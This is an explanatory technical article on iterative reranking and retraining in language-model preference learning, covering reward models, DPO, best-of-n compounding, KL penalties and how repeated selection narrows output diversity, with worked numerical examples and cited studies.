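# Iterative reranking and retraining in preference learning, and the narrowing of model outputs

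## How a sample, rank and retrain loop works

Iterative reranking and retraining is a way of improving a language model after its initial training on text. Developers sample several answers to each prompt from the model, rank them, train the model on the highest-ranked ones, and repeat the process with the improved model. This is a form of preference learning, which trains models on judgements that one answer is better than another. The model generates its own training data, so people (or some substitute for them) only have to judge the answers. But the model's outputs may narrow over repeated rounds, meaning that it gives fewer distinct answers to one prompt or across many.

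Suppose a user asks, "What can I cook tonight with eggs and rice?" A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and software draws an answer from that distribution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model, treated as a probability for each answer y to a prompt x, is called the *policy* and written π(y|x). Say that half of its answers suggest fried rice, 30% an omelette over rice and 15% rice pudding, while the other 5% are about the history of rice. The developer draws four answers and passes them to a *judge*, which may be a group of people, a program that checks results, the model itself, or a *reward model*, a second model trained to score answers. The judge ranks a fried rice recipe highest, the developer trains the model on it, and the model then suggests fried rice more often.

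```
policy = starting model
for each round:
    for each prompt:
        draw n answers from the policy
        score or rank them with the judge
        keep the winner(s), or pair a winner with a loser
    retrain on what was kept
    policy = the retrained model
```

Drawing n answers and keeping only the top one goes by the name *best-of-n*.

### The judge and the losses

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so a reward model usually starts from comparisons. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, reproduce one from a public dataset. A user wants to know how to get a girlfriend to cook more. The *chosen* answer suggests telling her how much the user enjoys and appreciates her cooking. The *rejected* answer asks whether the user has considered creating "more harmonious interactions". The pair records which answer won and nothing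 about the margin. To get from such pairs to scores, researchers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model: every answer has a hidden score r, and the gap between two scores fixes how often people pick one answer over the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

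where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a coin flip, a gap of 1 means that people pick the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Adding ten points to every answer to the same prompt changes nothing.

Training the reward model then means finding scores under which the recorded choices look likely. With y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

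$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A pair adds little to the loss when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and a lot when it scores the chosen answer lower. The reward model that Dong and colleagues trained matched the human choice on about 75% of held-out pairs. If training keeps pushing for a higher score from an imperfect model like this, the score can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, a problem called *overoptimisation*.

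The simplest way to retrain the policy is *supervised fine-tuning*. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, give the loss as

$$L_{SFT} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where y_t is the t-th token of an answer in the dataset D. The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to each next token of those answers. Minimising it therefore makes the policy imitate D, proportions included: if nine in ten surviving answers about eggs and rice suggest fried rice, the lowest loss belongs to a policy that suggests fried rice nine times in ten. When D holds only answers that survived the judge, the procedure is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. The losing answers play no part in it.

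Other methods also penalise the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it stood before preference training. They measure the move by the *KL divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose one round shifts the shares of the four kinds of answer from 50, 30, 15 and 5% to 80, 15, 4 and 1%. Ignoring differences of wording, the policy has moved 0.20 nats. A policy that always suggests fried rice has moved only 0.69 nats, whereas one that always lectures on the history of rice has moved 3.0. As Dong and colleagues point out, this form of the divergence holds the policy back from answers that the initial model would hardly ever give. Dropping answers that the initial model did give increases the divergence much less, so a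 policy can narrow without moving far.

The usual training objective sets the score against this distance:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

The *KL weight* β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and also preserves variety. The fried rice arithmetic suggests that it preserves variety only partially at best.

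This objective has an exact solution, and direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from rearranging it. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible text, which is out of reach in practice. But one can solve the equation for the score, which gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and put that into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the gap between two answers to the same prompt matters there, so the Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning step:

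$$L_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer is now than under the reference model, and the loss falls when the chosen answer has gained more than the rejected one. A training step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, most strongly on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can also fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's logarithm falls faster. The probability they lose goes to answers outside the pair.

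### Offline within a round, fresh between rounds

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, uses "offline" only for learning entirely from a fixed dataset. Each round of the loop fits that definition, because the training answers stay the same even though the policy that wrote them is out of date after the first update. Between rounds, the developer samples new answers. These are *on-policy*, meaning they come from the current policy, until the next update.

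The sample, rank and retrain loop closely resembles an older setup in reinforcement learning called "growing-batch" learning. Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues (2023) describe this setup in *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning*. A fixed policy gathers a batch of data, which is added to the earlier batches before the next update. They warn that a few such cycles yield data of much lower quality and diversity than continual interaction does. Their warning concerns settings where each deployment is expensive, so it applies only partly to language models, which can produce new answers whenever someone pays for the computation.

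In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Training is fully online if the model is refreshed after every update, and offline if it is never refreshed. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, at several refresh intervals. On Math500, a test of mathematics problems, the starting model got 47.4% right, offline DPO got 53.7%, and DPO with a refresh every 100 updates got 58.9%, about the same as with a refresh after every update. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges answers to open-ended requests, the win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline DPO, 81.6% with a refresh every ten updates, and 83.1% with fully online training. Occasional refreshes therefore gave most of the gain over offline training, and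 refreshing after every update added little. The experiment covers only one model, though, and developers usually run iterative DPO through the whole dataset before each refresh, which can take far more than 100 updates. The results support using fresh data but don't show how few rounds would be enough.

Researchers accept slightly stale answers for practical reasons. Keeping the sampling policy fixed for a round separates data collection from training, which Singh and colleagues argue makes the method easier to scale to large models. Dong and colleagues note that their loop needs only one model in memory at a time, while PPO, a standard online algorithm, typically needs four.

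### Choices that separate one loop from another

Two loops that follow the pseudocode above can still behave quite differently, depending on which answers they keep. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Lambert, gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer per prompt gives scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five best answers overall gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The average score is higher, but the third prompt now supplies two answers and the fifth supplies none. A loop that keeps the best answers overall trains on the prompts that the model already handles well (or that the judge happens to score generously) and drops the others, which can cause narrowing across prompts. If a checker only marks answers right or wrong, a developer can keep every correct answer, and several solutions to the same problem may survive.

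A loop that trains on pairs also needs a rule for choosing them. For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. For mathematics problems, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. They skipped problems where the model's sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect, because these yield no pair. The hardest problems can therefore stay out of the training data until the model answers them correctly at least once.

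The developer can start each round from the latest model, or return to the original weights and train those on the newer, better answers. Singh and colleagues returned to the base model every round to limit drift. They report about the same performance on the trained task as when continuing from the last round, and much better transfer to other tasks. The developer also decides separately whether to update the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues either held it fixed or updated it together with the model that generates the answers. With a fixed reference, the KL penalty measures all change since the start of training. With a moving reference, it measures only the change since the last update, so many small permitted changes can add up to a large one over a long run.

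A growing-batch loop pools the answers from every round, whereas Singh and colleagues built a new dataset each round from the current policy alone. Pooling keeps answers in the training data that the policy no longer gives, but it also means training on older, weaker text. Some loops also mix in answers written by people. Singh and colleagues left these out, arguing that they may be hard to get and are not always the best ones to learn from.

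Finally, the judge can stay fixed or change along with the policy. A unit test or an answer key needs no updating. A reward model is less reliable because it learned from comparisons between an earlier policy's answers, and after a few rounds it has to score text unlike anything in its training data. Retraining it on new comparisons addresses this, but brings back the cost of human labels that the loop was supposed to save. When the policy acts as its own judge, each round of retraining also changes the judge.

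### From reranking to retraining

Engineers first used ranking at answer time, without changing the model. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) addressed chatbots that relied on stock replies. Four phrases, among them "I don't know", made up 32% of one system's output. One remedy was to generate a long list of candidate replies and rerank it by how well each reply predicted the user's message. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed how much ranking could improve results. Their model solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each. When it made 100 attempts per problem, choosing the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, and using unit tests to choose solved 77.5%. This approach requires generating 100 answers for every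 request, whereas training on the winners does that work once, in advance. Lambert describes best-of-n, which keeps the top-ranked of n answers, as rejection sampling without the fine-tuning. The name "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where one draws from an easy distribution and throws away the draws that fail a test. Singh and colleagues place the training version in a line of methods that includes Expert Iteration (2017), which used search to find better outputs than the policy's own and then trained the policy to imitate them. Lambert lists WebGPT, a question-answering system that browsed the web, and Meta's Llama 2 chat models among the language models that used rejection sampling.

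The 2015 paper also reported that reranking's weak point is its dependence on a varied list of candidates. If the loop narrows the policy, the judge has less varied candidates to choose from in the next round, so it matters how one measures variety.

### Measuring narrowing

A researcher can measure how varied a model's outputs are by comparing many answers to one prompt, or one answer each to many prompts. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, for instance if its answers to each question vary in content but all its replies open and are structured the same way.

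*Entropy* is the most direct measure:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when the policy always gives the same answer and largest when all answers are equally likely. Taking e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, a method ecologists use for counting species. The eggs-and-rice policy starts with an entropy of 1.14 nats, or 3.1 effective kinds of answer. After the shift to 80, 15, 4 and 1%, its entropy is 0.64 nats, or 1.9 effective kinds. These figures assume someone has already sorted the answers by dish. Entropy computed on raw text counts two wordings of the same recipe as different answers.

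An even simpler measure uses *distinct n-grams*, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The 2015 chatbot paper divided the number of different n-grams by the total number of words generated. Longer texts repeat more n-grams, which lowers their score. A corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides instead by the number of different n-grams expected from random draws of the same length. Both versions measure only surface wording.

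To get at meaning, researchers use an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a list of numbers such that similar texts land close together. The usual summary is the mean distance between all pairs of answers. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, object that this average loses sensitivity as variety grows. Their alternative takes the table K of similarities between n answers, finds the eigenvalues λ of K/n, and computes

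$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The result is the effective number of distinct answers. It is 1 if all the answers are identical and n if no two have anything in common. The difference is easy to see with 16 answers split into groups of equal size, where answers are identical within a group and have nothing in common across groups.

| Groups among 16 answers | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
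|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16 |

A model that drops from sixteen kinds of answer to eight has lost half its range, and the mean distance barely moves.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets in which they separately controlled the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how different the categories were from each other. No measure responded to only one of the three. On Wikipedia sentences, the mean pairwise distance, which is the most common choice, did clearly worse than several others, including the Vendi score, and where it did badly depended on the embedding model. Each dataset had 10,000 sentences, so the ranking of measures may not hold for sixteen long answers to one prompt, though the dependence on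 the embedding model is more likely to carry over.

The measures can also contradict each other. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of open models, through its training stages and drew 16 answers per prompt. On story-writing prompts, the final reasoning version's answers were far more varied than the base model's by n-grams (EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but far less varied by embeddings (mean distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20). Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied wording for much the same content. The Vendi score also fell, from 6.9 to about 2.6, but they computed it from the same embeddings and do not count it as independent confirmation.

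Some variety is also undesirable. A weak model's answers to an arithmetic problem, for example, differ partly because many are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity both across all answers and across correct answers only. On IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss of diversity remained when they counted only correct answers. On HumanEval, the programming problems of Chen and colleagues, less than 10% remained, so almost all of the lost diversity there had come from wrong answers.

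Where a checker exists, *pass@k* avoids embeddings altogether. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n ≥ k answers per problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging over problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half scores 50% at both pass@1 and pass@16. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time scores 30% at pass@1 and 99.7% at pass@16. The Olmo models showed a milder reversal on HumanEval, where the reasoning version led the instruction-tuned one at pass@1, by 87.7% to 81.2%, but trailed it at pass@16, by 95.7% to 98.2%. However, pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers, because one working program per problem is enough for a perfect score.

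All of these numbers depend on the sampling *temperature*, a setting that flattens or sharpens the policy's distribution before each draw. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where more varied attempts help. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, so their comparison probably understates how varied the base model's outputs are in normal use.

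## What theory says about repeated selection with a fixed judge

If the judge stays fixed and retraining is exact, we can derive mathematically how far the loop moves the policy, how much variety it removes and where it stops. Exact retraining means that after each round, the policy gives every answer the probability that answer had after selection. Real training only approximates this, so the results serve as a baseline for the experiments.

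### Best-of-n, once and repeatedly

Take one prompt and a judge whose scores are continuous, so that no two answers tie. Let F(s) be the probability that a single answer from the starting model scores at most s. The best of n answers scores at most s only if all n do, so the best score has cumulative distribution F(s)ⁿ.

The consequences are easier to see in percentiles. Let u = F(r(y)) be the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the winner it has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so an exact round gives

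$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\cdot n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

With n = 4, the very best answers become four times as likely, a median answer becomes half as likely, and an answer at the 25th percentile keeps only a sixteenth of its probability. Averaging over u gives the chance that the new policy beats the starting model, and the distance between them:

$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

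The win rate of best-of-n against the starting model also follows from counting. If the starting model generates n + 1 answers and best-of-n chooses from n of them, the remaining answer is the best of all n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

For language models, the KL formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and showed that the bound can be far too high when a few answers hold most of the probability. The eggs-and-rice policy is an example if the judge scores only the dish. Suppose the judge ranks fried rice, which has half the probability, first and the other three kinds of answer in order of their shares. Best-of-4 then misses fried rice only when all four draws miss it, which happens one time in 16.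 The share of fried rice rises from 50% to 94% and the effective number of kinds falls from 3.1 to 1.3, yet the true KL divergence is only 0.48 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula. As n increases, the true divergence stays below 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula is accurate when n times the probability of the chosen answer is small. Long open-ended answers usually meet that condition, but answers to "What is the capital of France?" do not, and for that question the formula was already loose at n of about 20. Ties lower the win rate in the same way, so n/(n + 1) is also an upper bound.

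A second round starts from the distribution Fⁿ and raises it to the power n again, giving F to the power n². T exact rounds of best-of-n are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-nᵀ. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity as the basis of a training method.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | Win rate over the starting model | KL from the starting model, at most |
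|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 nats |
| 2 | best of 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 nats |
| 3 | best of 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 nats |
| 6 | best of 4,096 | 99.98% | 7.32 nats |

Three rounds use 12 draws per prompt and have the effect of 64. This is the basic argument for repeating the loop, and it works because each round selects from the better answers produced by the round before. The win rate over the starting model soon gets close to its maximum, but each round still beats the previous one 80% of the time, and the policy keeps moving away from the starting model by close to log 4, or 1.39 nats, per round. A developer who only compares each model with its predecessor would see steady progress for as long as the judge can tell answers apart.

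The loss of variety is easiest to calculate for a policy that starts out spread evenly over many answers, because its KL divergence from the starting policy then equals the entropy it has lost. With 10,000 equally likely answers, three rounds of best-of-4 reduce the effective number of answers to about 420. If there are no ties, repeated selection converges on the highest-ranked answer that the starting model could give to each prompt, because selection cannot raise a probability of zero. Convergence is fast even when that answer is rare at first. With best-of-4, a top-ranked answer that starts with a probability of one in a thousand reaches 6% after three rounds, 64% after five and 98% after six.

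Sessa and colleagues also relate best-of-n to the KL-penalised objective. In the continuous case, best-of-n is the exact optimum when the reward is log u and the KL weight is β = 1/(n − 1). One round of best-of-4 corresponds to β = 1/3 and three rounds to β = 1/63, so repeating the loop loosens the penalty very quickly. Because log u depends only on ranks, rescaling the judge's scores without reordering them changes nothing. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so this reward does more to suppress bad answers than to favour the very best.

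They tested the compounding on a news summarisation task by training a small model to imitate best-of-n of a copy of itself, which they refreshed every 1,000 steps. In runs without refreshes, the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller n. With refreshes, best-of-2 and best-of-4 kept gaining, and their reward at a given KL divergence was about the same as in single rounds with larger n. The results agree with the identity in direction, but the test covered only one task and one model.

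*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an alternative to adding more rounds of best-of-n, in which the model still draws n answers after deployment and training prepares the policy to supply those candidates. The trained policy mixes its best answers with more varied ones, and the mix becomes more varied as n grows. In the usual loop of selection and retraining, the final policy answers with a single draw, and nothing in the objective rewards keeping alternatives.

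### When the judge only tends to pick the better answer

People do not reliably choose the best candidate. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, therefore studied soft selection. Their motivating case is an image generator that offers four pictures of which the user keeps one, but the mathematics applies equally to text. The user picks candidate k out of K with probability proportional to e raised to its reward, which for two candidates is the Bradley-Terry model. The next model trains only on the picks. An exact round multiplies the probability of each answer y by

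$$H_t(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_i)}}\right]$$

where the other K − 1 candidates come from the current policy. The factor is always below K. With four candidates, an answer at 1% cannot pass 4% in one round, however good it is.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance:

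$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\big[e^{r}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here r\* is the highest reward among the answers that the first model could give. Selection raises the average when the answers differ in reward and leaves it unchanged when they are all equally good. Since the average can never exceed e^{r\*}, the gains over all rounds have a finite sum, so the variance must shrink to zero.

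The proof also shows that the policy converges to the first model's distribution, restricted to the answers with the highest reward and rescaled to add up to one, provided that the first model gives those answers some positive probability in total. H depends on an answer only through its reward, so two answers with the same reward always grow or shrink by the same factor, and the odds between them never change. Variety among the highest-reward answers therefore survives any number of rounds. Even slightly worse answers eventually disappear, though a smaller gap in reward makes this take longer. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the analysis to users whose individual preferences fluctuate, and arrives at the same limit when the fluctuations are zero.

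Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the result with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500 by soft selection. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model came to produce almost only aeroplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, whatever the class. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions drifted further apart with each round. Repeated selection can therefore narrow a model's outputs on a trait that nobody meant to select for.

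With very many candidates, the multiplying factor simplifies to e^{r(y)} divided by its average under the current policy. After t rounds, the policy is proportional to the starting probability times e^{t·r(y)}. The solution of the KL-penalised objective is proportional to the reference probability times e^{r(y)/β}, so the two policies are the same when the starting policy is the reference and β = 1/t. Ten rounds, for example, correspond to a KL weight of 0.1, even though the training has no explicit penalty. This correspondence holds when the model trains only on selected answers; mixing in real data or anchoring each round to a reference model changes the outcome.

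### Variety can rise before it falls

A small example shows how repeated selection approaches its limit. A model gives three answers with shares of 70%, 25% and 5% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so its most common answer has the lowest reward. Each round multiplies every share by e^{reward}, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Round | Share, reward 0 | Share, reward 1 | Share, reward 2 | Mean reward | Entropy (nats) | KL from the start (nats) |
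|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 0.81 | 1.06 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 13% | 35% | 52% | 1.38 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 3% | 19% | 78% | 1.75 | 0.61 | 2.00 |

The mean reward and the distance from the start rise in every round, but entropy rises and then falls. Selection first moves probability from an overused answer to rarer ones, which evens out the shares. Once the best answer is the most common, further selection can only concentrate probability on it. If the shares had been reversed, with 70% on the best answer, entropy would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.40 nats in the first round.

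A round can therefore widen or narrow the output, depending on how closely the judge's ranking matches how likely the policy is to produce each answer. If the model starts far from the judge's preferences, a study that measures diversity after a single round could find an increase even when further rounds would lead to a single answer.

The example also shows that the variance bound can be far below the actual gain. With many candidates, the exact gain in the average of e^r is the variance of e^r divided by its current average. In the first round, the average rises from 1.75 to 3.02, a gain of 1.27, while the bound guarantees only 0.30.

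### When the judge only marks answers right or wrong

For mathematics and programming the judge is often a checker, and the developer may keep every correct answer. If the policy answers a problem correctly with probability w, exact retraining gives

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(y \mid x)/w & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The new policy is the old one conditioned on the answer being correct. Beirami and colleagues analysed the equivalent procedure of redrawing until an answer passes, and found a KL divergence of log(1/w), which is 1.20 nats for a problem that the policy solves 30% of the time. If the first round is exact, every answer passes in the second, so the developer keeps them all and the policy stays the same, having reached its fixed point.

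Suppose that the 30% of answers that are correct come from three methods, with shares of 20%, 8% and 2%. After the round, the methods have shares of about 67%, 27% and 7%, so the odds among them are still 10 to 4 to 1. The policy has less variety overall because the wrong answers are gone, but the variety among correct answers has not changed.

With graded scores, the same procedure keeps every answer above a threshold, and it moves the policy further from the starting model than best-of-n does for the same win rate. Keeping the top 40% of answers gives an 80% win rate over the starting model and moves the policy 0.92 nats away from it, whereas best-of-4 reaches the same win rate by moving at most 0.64 nats.

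If a model trained in this way loses some of its correct methods in experiments, the loss must come from finite samples, additional selection, or the training procedure, not from conditioning on correctness.

Finite samples remove rare methods by chance. Suppose a round yields 16 correct answers to the problem above. The rarest method makes up one in 15 correct answers on average, so there is a 33% chance that none of the 16 uses it. If none does and retraining copies the sample exactly, the method cannot return. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that for the simplest language models, which only record word frequencies, retraining on finite samples of their own text is identical to the Wright-Fisher process, the standard model of random drift in population genetics. Each item's expected share stays the same between generations, yet rare items keep dropping out. With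 16 answers per round, the chance that two random answers use different methods falls by a sixteenth per round on average, so it halves in about 11 rounds.

Drift is much slower when samples are large. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates that, with near-optimal estimation, a model may take a very large number of rounds to forget fairly frequent words and phrases. This is reassuring for training on a whole corpus, but less so for a loop that keeps a handful of answers per prompt. Drift matters less in such a loop if the model can relearn a lost method from its answers to other prompts.

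Developers can easily add further selection without noticing. Keeping the shortest correct solution, or the one a reward model scores highest, is best-of-n selection among the correct answers, so all the compounding described above returns. Keeping one correct answer at random is neutral on average.

The training procedure can narrow the policy even when sampling and selection are neutral. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, studied reinforcement learning with a checker, in particular GRPO, which draws a group of answers and credits each according to how it compares with the group's average. All correct answers in a group receive the same credit, so a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores as well on the objective as one that uses a hundred correct answers equally often. But a common correct answer appears in more of the samples, so training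 reinforces it more. Lochab and colleagues show that the expected change in the log odds between two correct answers is proportional to the difference between their current probabilities. On average, the more probable answer therefore extends its lead, and does so faster as the lead grows.

Outputs can narrow even without sampling noise. Suppose a policy stores one adjustable number per answer and turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. It starts with two correct answers at 40% and 20%, and a wrong one at 40%. Exact conditioning on correctness would give the correct answers 67% and 33%, preserving their two-to-one odds. If training instead follows the exact gradient of the success rate in small steps, the odds grow to six to one by the time the wrong answer falls to 2%. Sampling noise adds to the narrowing by breaking ties. In a toy experiment by Lochab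 and colleagues, GRPO collapsed onto one of three correct answers even when they started out equally likely, and chance decided which. Once an answer's probability is far below one over the group size, it hardly ever appears in a group and has little prospect of recovering.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar bias for the KL-penalised objective, so a KL penalty alone does not remove the problem. Among correct answers, those the base model already favours are more likely to gain probability.

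How far this carries over to the sample, rank and retrain loop depends on how long each round lasts. If supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers runs until the loss stops falling, the model ends up producing answers in the same proportions as the data, whatever path training took. Taking a few gradient steps and then sampling again is much closer to the reinforcement learning case. Frequent refreshes, which gave better scores in the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, may therefore reduce variety among correct answers.

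### When the model is its own judge

So far the judge has supplied information that the policy lacked. A model that ranks its own answers gains no such information, because processing its own output cannot add information about the world. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) attributes the model's improvement to *sharpening*, which moves probability towards the answers that the model already scores highest. The gain is computational. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently. Training the model on the most probable of many sampled answers does that search in advance.

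The most probable complete answer can differ from the one found by choosing the most probable word at each step. Suppose a model starts 60% of its answers with word A and then picks evenly among ten endings, and starts the other 40% with word B and always ends them the same way. The most probable complete answer is the one that starts with B, which has a probability of 40%, while each answer that starts with A has 6%. Choosing word by word gives an answer that starts with A. Huang and colleagues prove that word-by-word choice is guaranteed to find the most probable complete answer once that answer has more than half of the probability, so sharpening only has to raise its probability above one half.

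If the self-assigned reward is the log-probability of the answer, the KL-penalised objective again has an exact solution. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, identify it as the *power distribution*:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

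Setting β = 1 squares the probability of each whole answer and rescales the results. In the two-word example, this raises the probability of the answer that starts with B from 40% to 82%. Squaring the probabilities word by word, as a lower sampling temperature does, would reduce it to 31%.

Over several rounds, the result depends on which model judges. If the first model remains the judge while the policy changes, each round adds 1/β to the exponent on the original distribution, so three rounds with β = 1 give its fourth power. If the current policy judges its own answers, the policy concentrates at an accelerating rate because each round multiplies the exponent by 1 + 1/β, giving the eighth power after three rounds with β = 1.

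Raising a distribution to a power above one lowers its entropy unless all possible answers are equally likely. The early widening in the three-answer example cannot happen here, because the judge by construction favors the answers the policy already gives most often. Squaring the shares of 70%, 25% and 5% takes entropy from 0.75 to 0.38 nats in one step. It also lowers the mean reward from 0.35 to 0.12, because the most common answer has the lowest reward.

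Tomihari and Sato prove the general rule behind this. As α increases, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the log-probability under the current power distribution. Sharpening therefore helps when more probable answers tend to be correct and does harm when they tend to be wrong. On Math500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 50.8% right with ordinary sampling and 71.4% when they sampled approximately from the fourth power of its distribution. A copy fine-tuned on such samples for 500 other problems reached 64.3% with ordinary sampling. A network with random weights, whose probabilities carry no information about mathematics, stayed at zero. But lowering the temperature of the original model gave 68.3%, so much of the gain was available without retraining.

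### What finite samples add

Exact retraining predicts that a pass/fail loop finishes in one round, and real loops improve gradually over several. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, take this mismatch as their starting point and attribute it to finite data. A weak model produces few correct answers, so the next round trains on little and learns imprecisely. The slightly better model that results produces more correct answers, and the next training set is larger. Leaving out two small corrections, their guarantee for the success rate V has the form

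$$V_{t+1} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{a}{\sqrt{V_t}}$$

where a shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions per round. Take a = 0.2. From a starting success rate of 30%, the guaranteed rate climbs to 63%, 75% and 77%, and then stops. From 2%, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. The guarantee improves from round to round only for starting rates between about 4% and 77%. With four times as many questions a falls to 0.1, and the range widens to between 1% and 89%.

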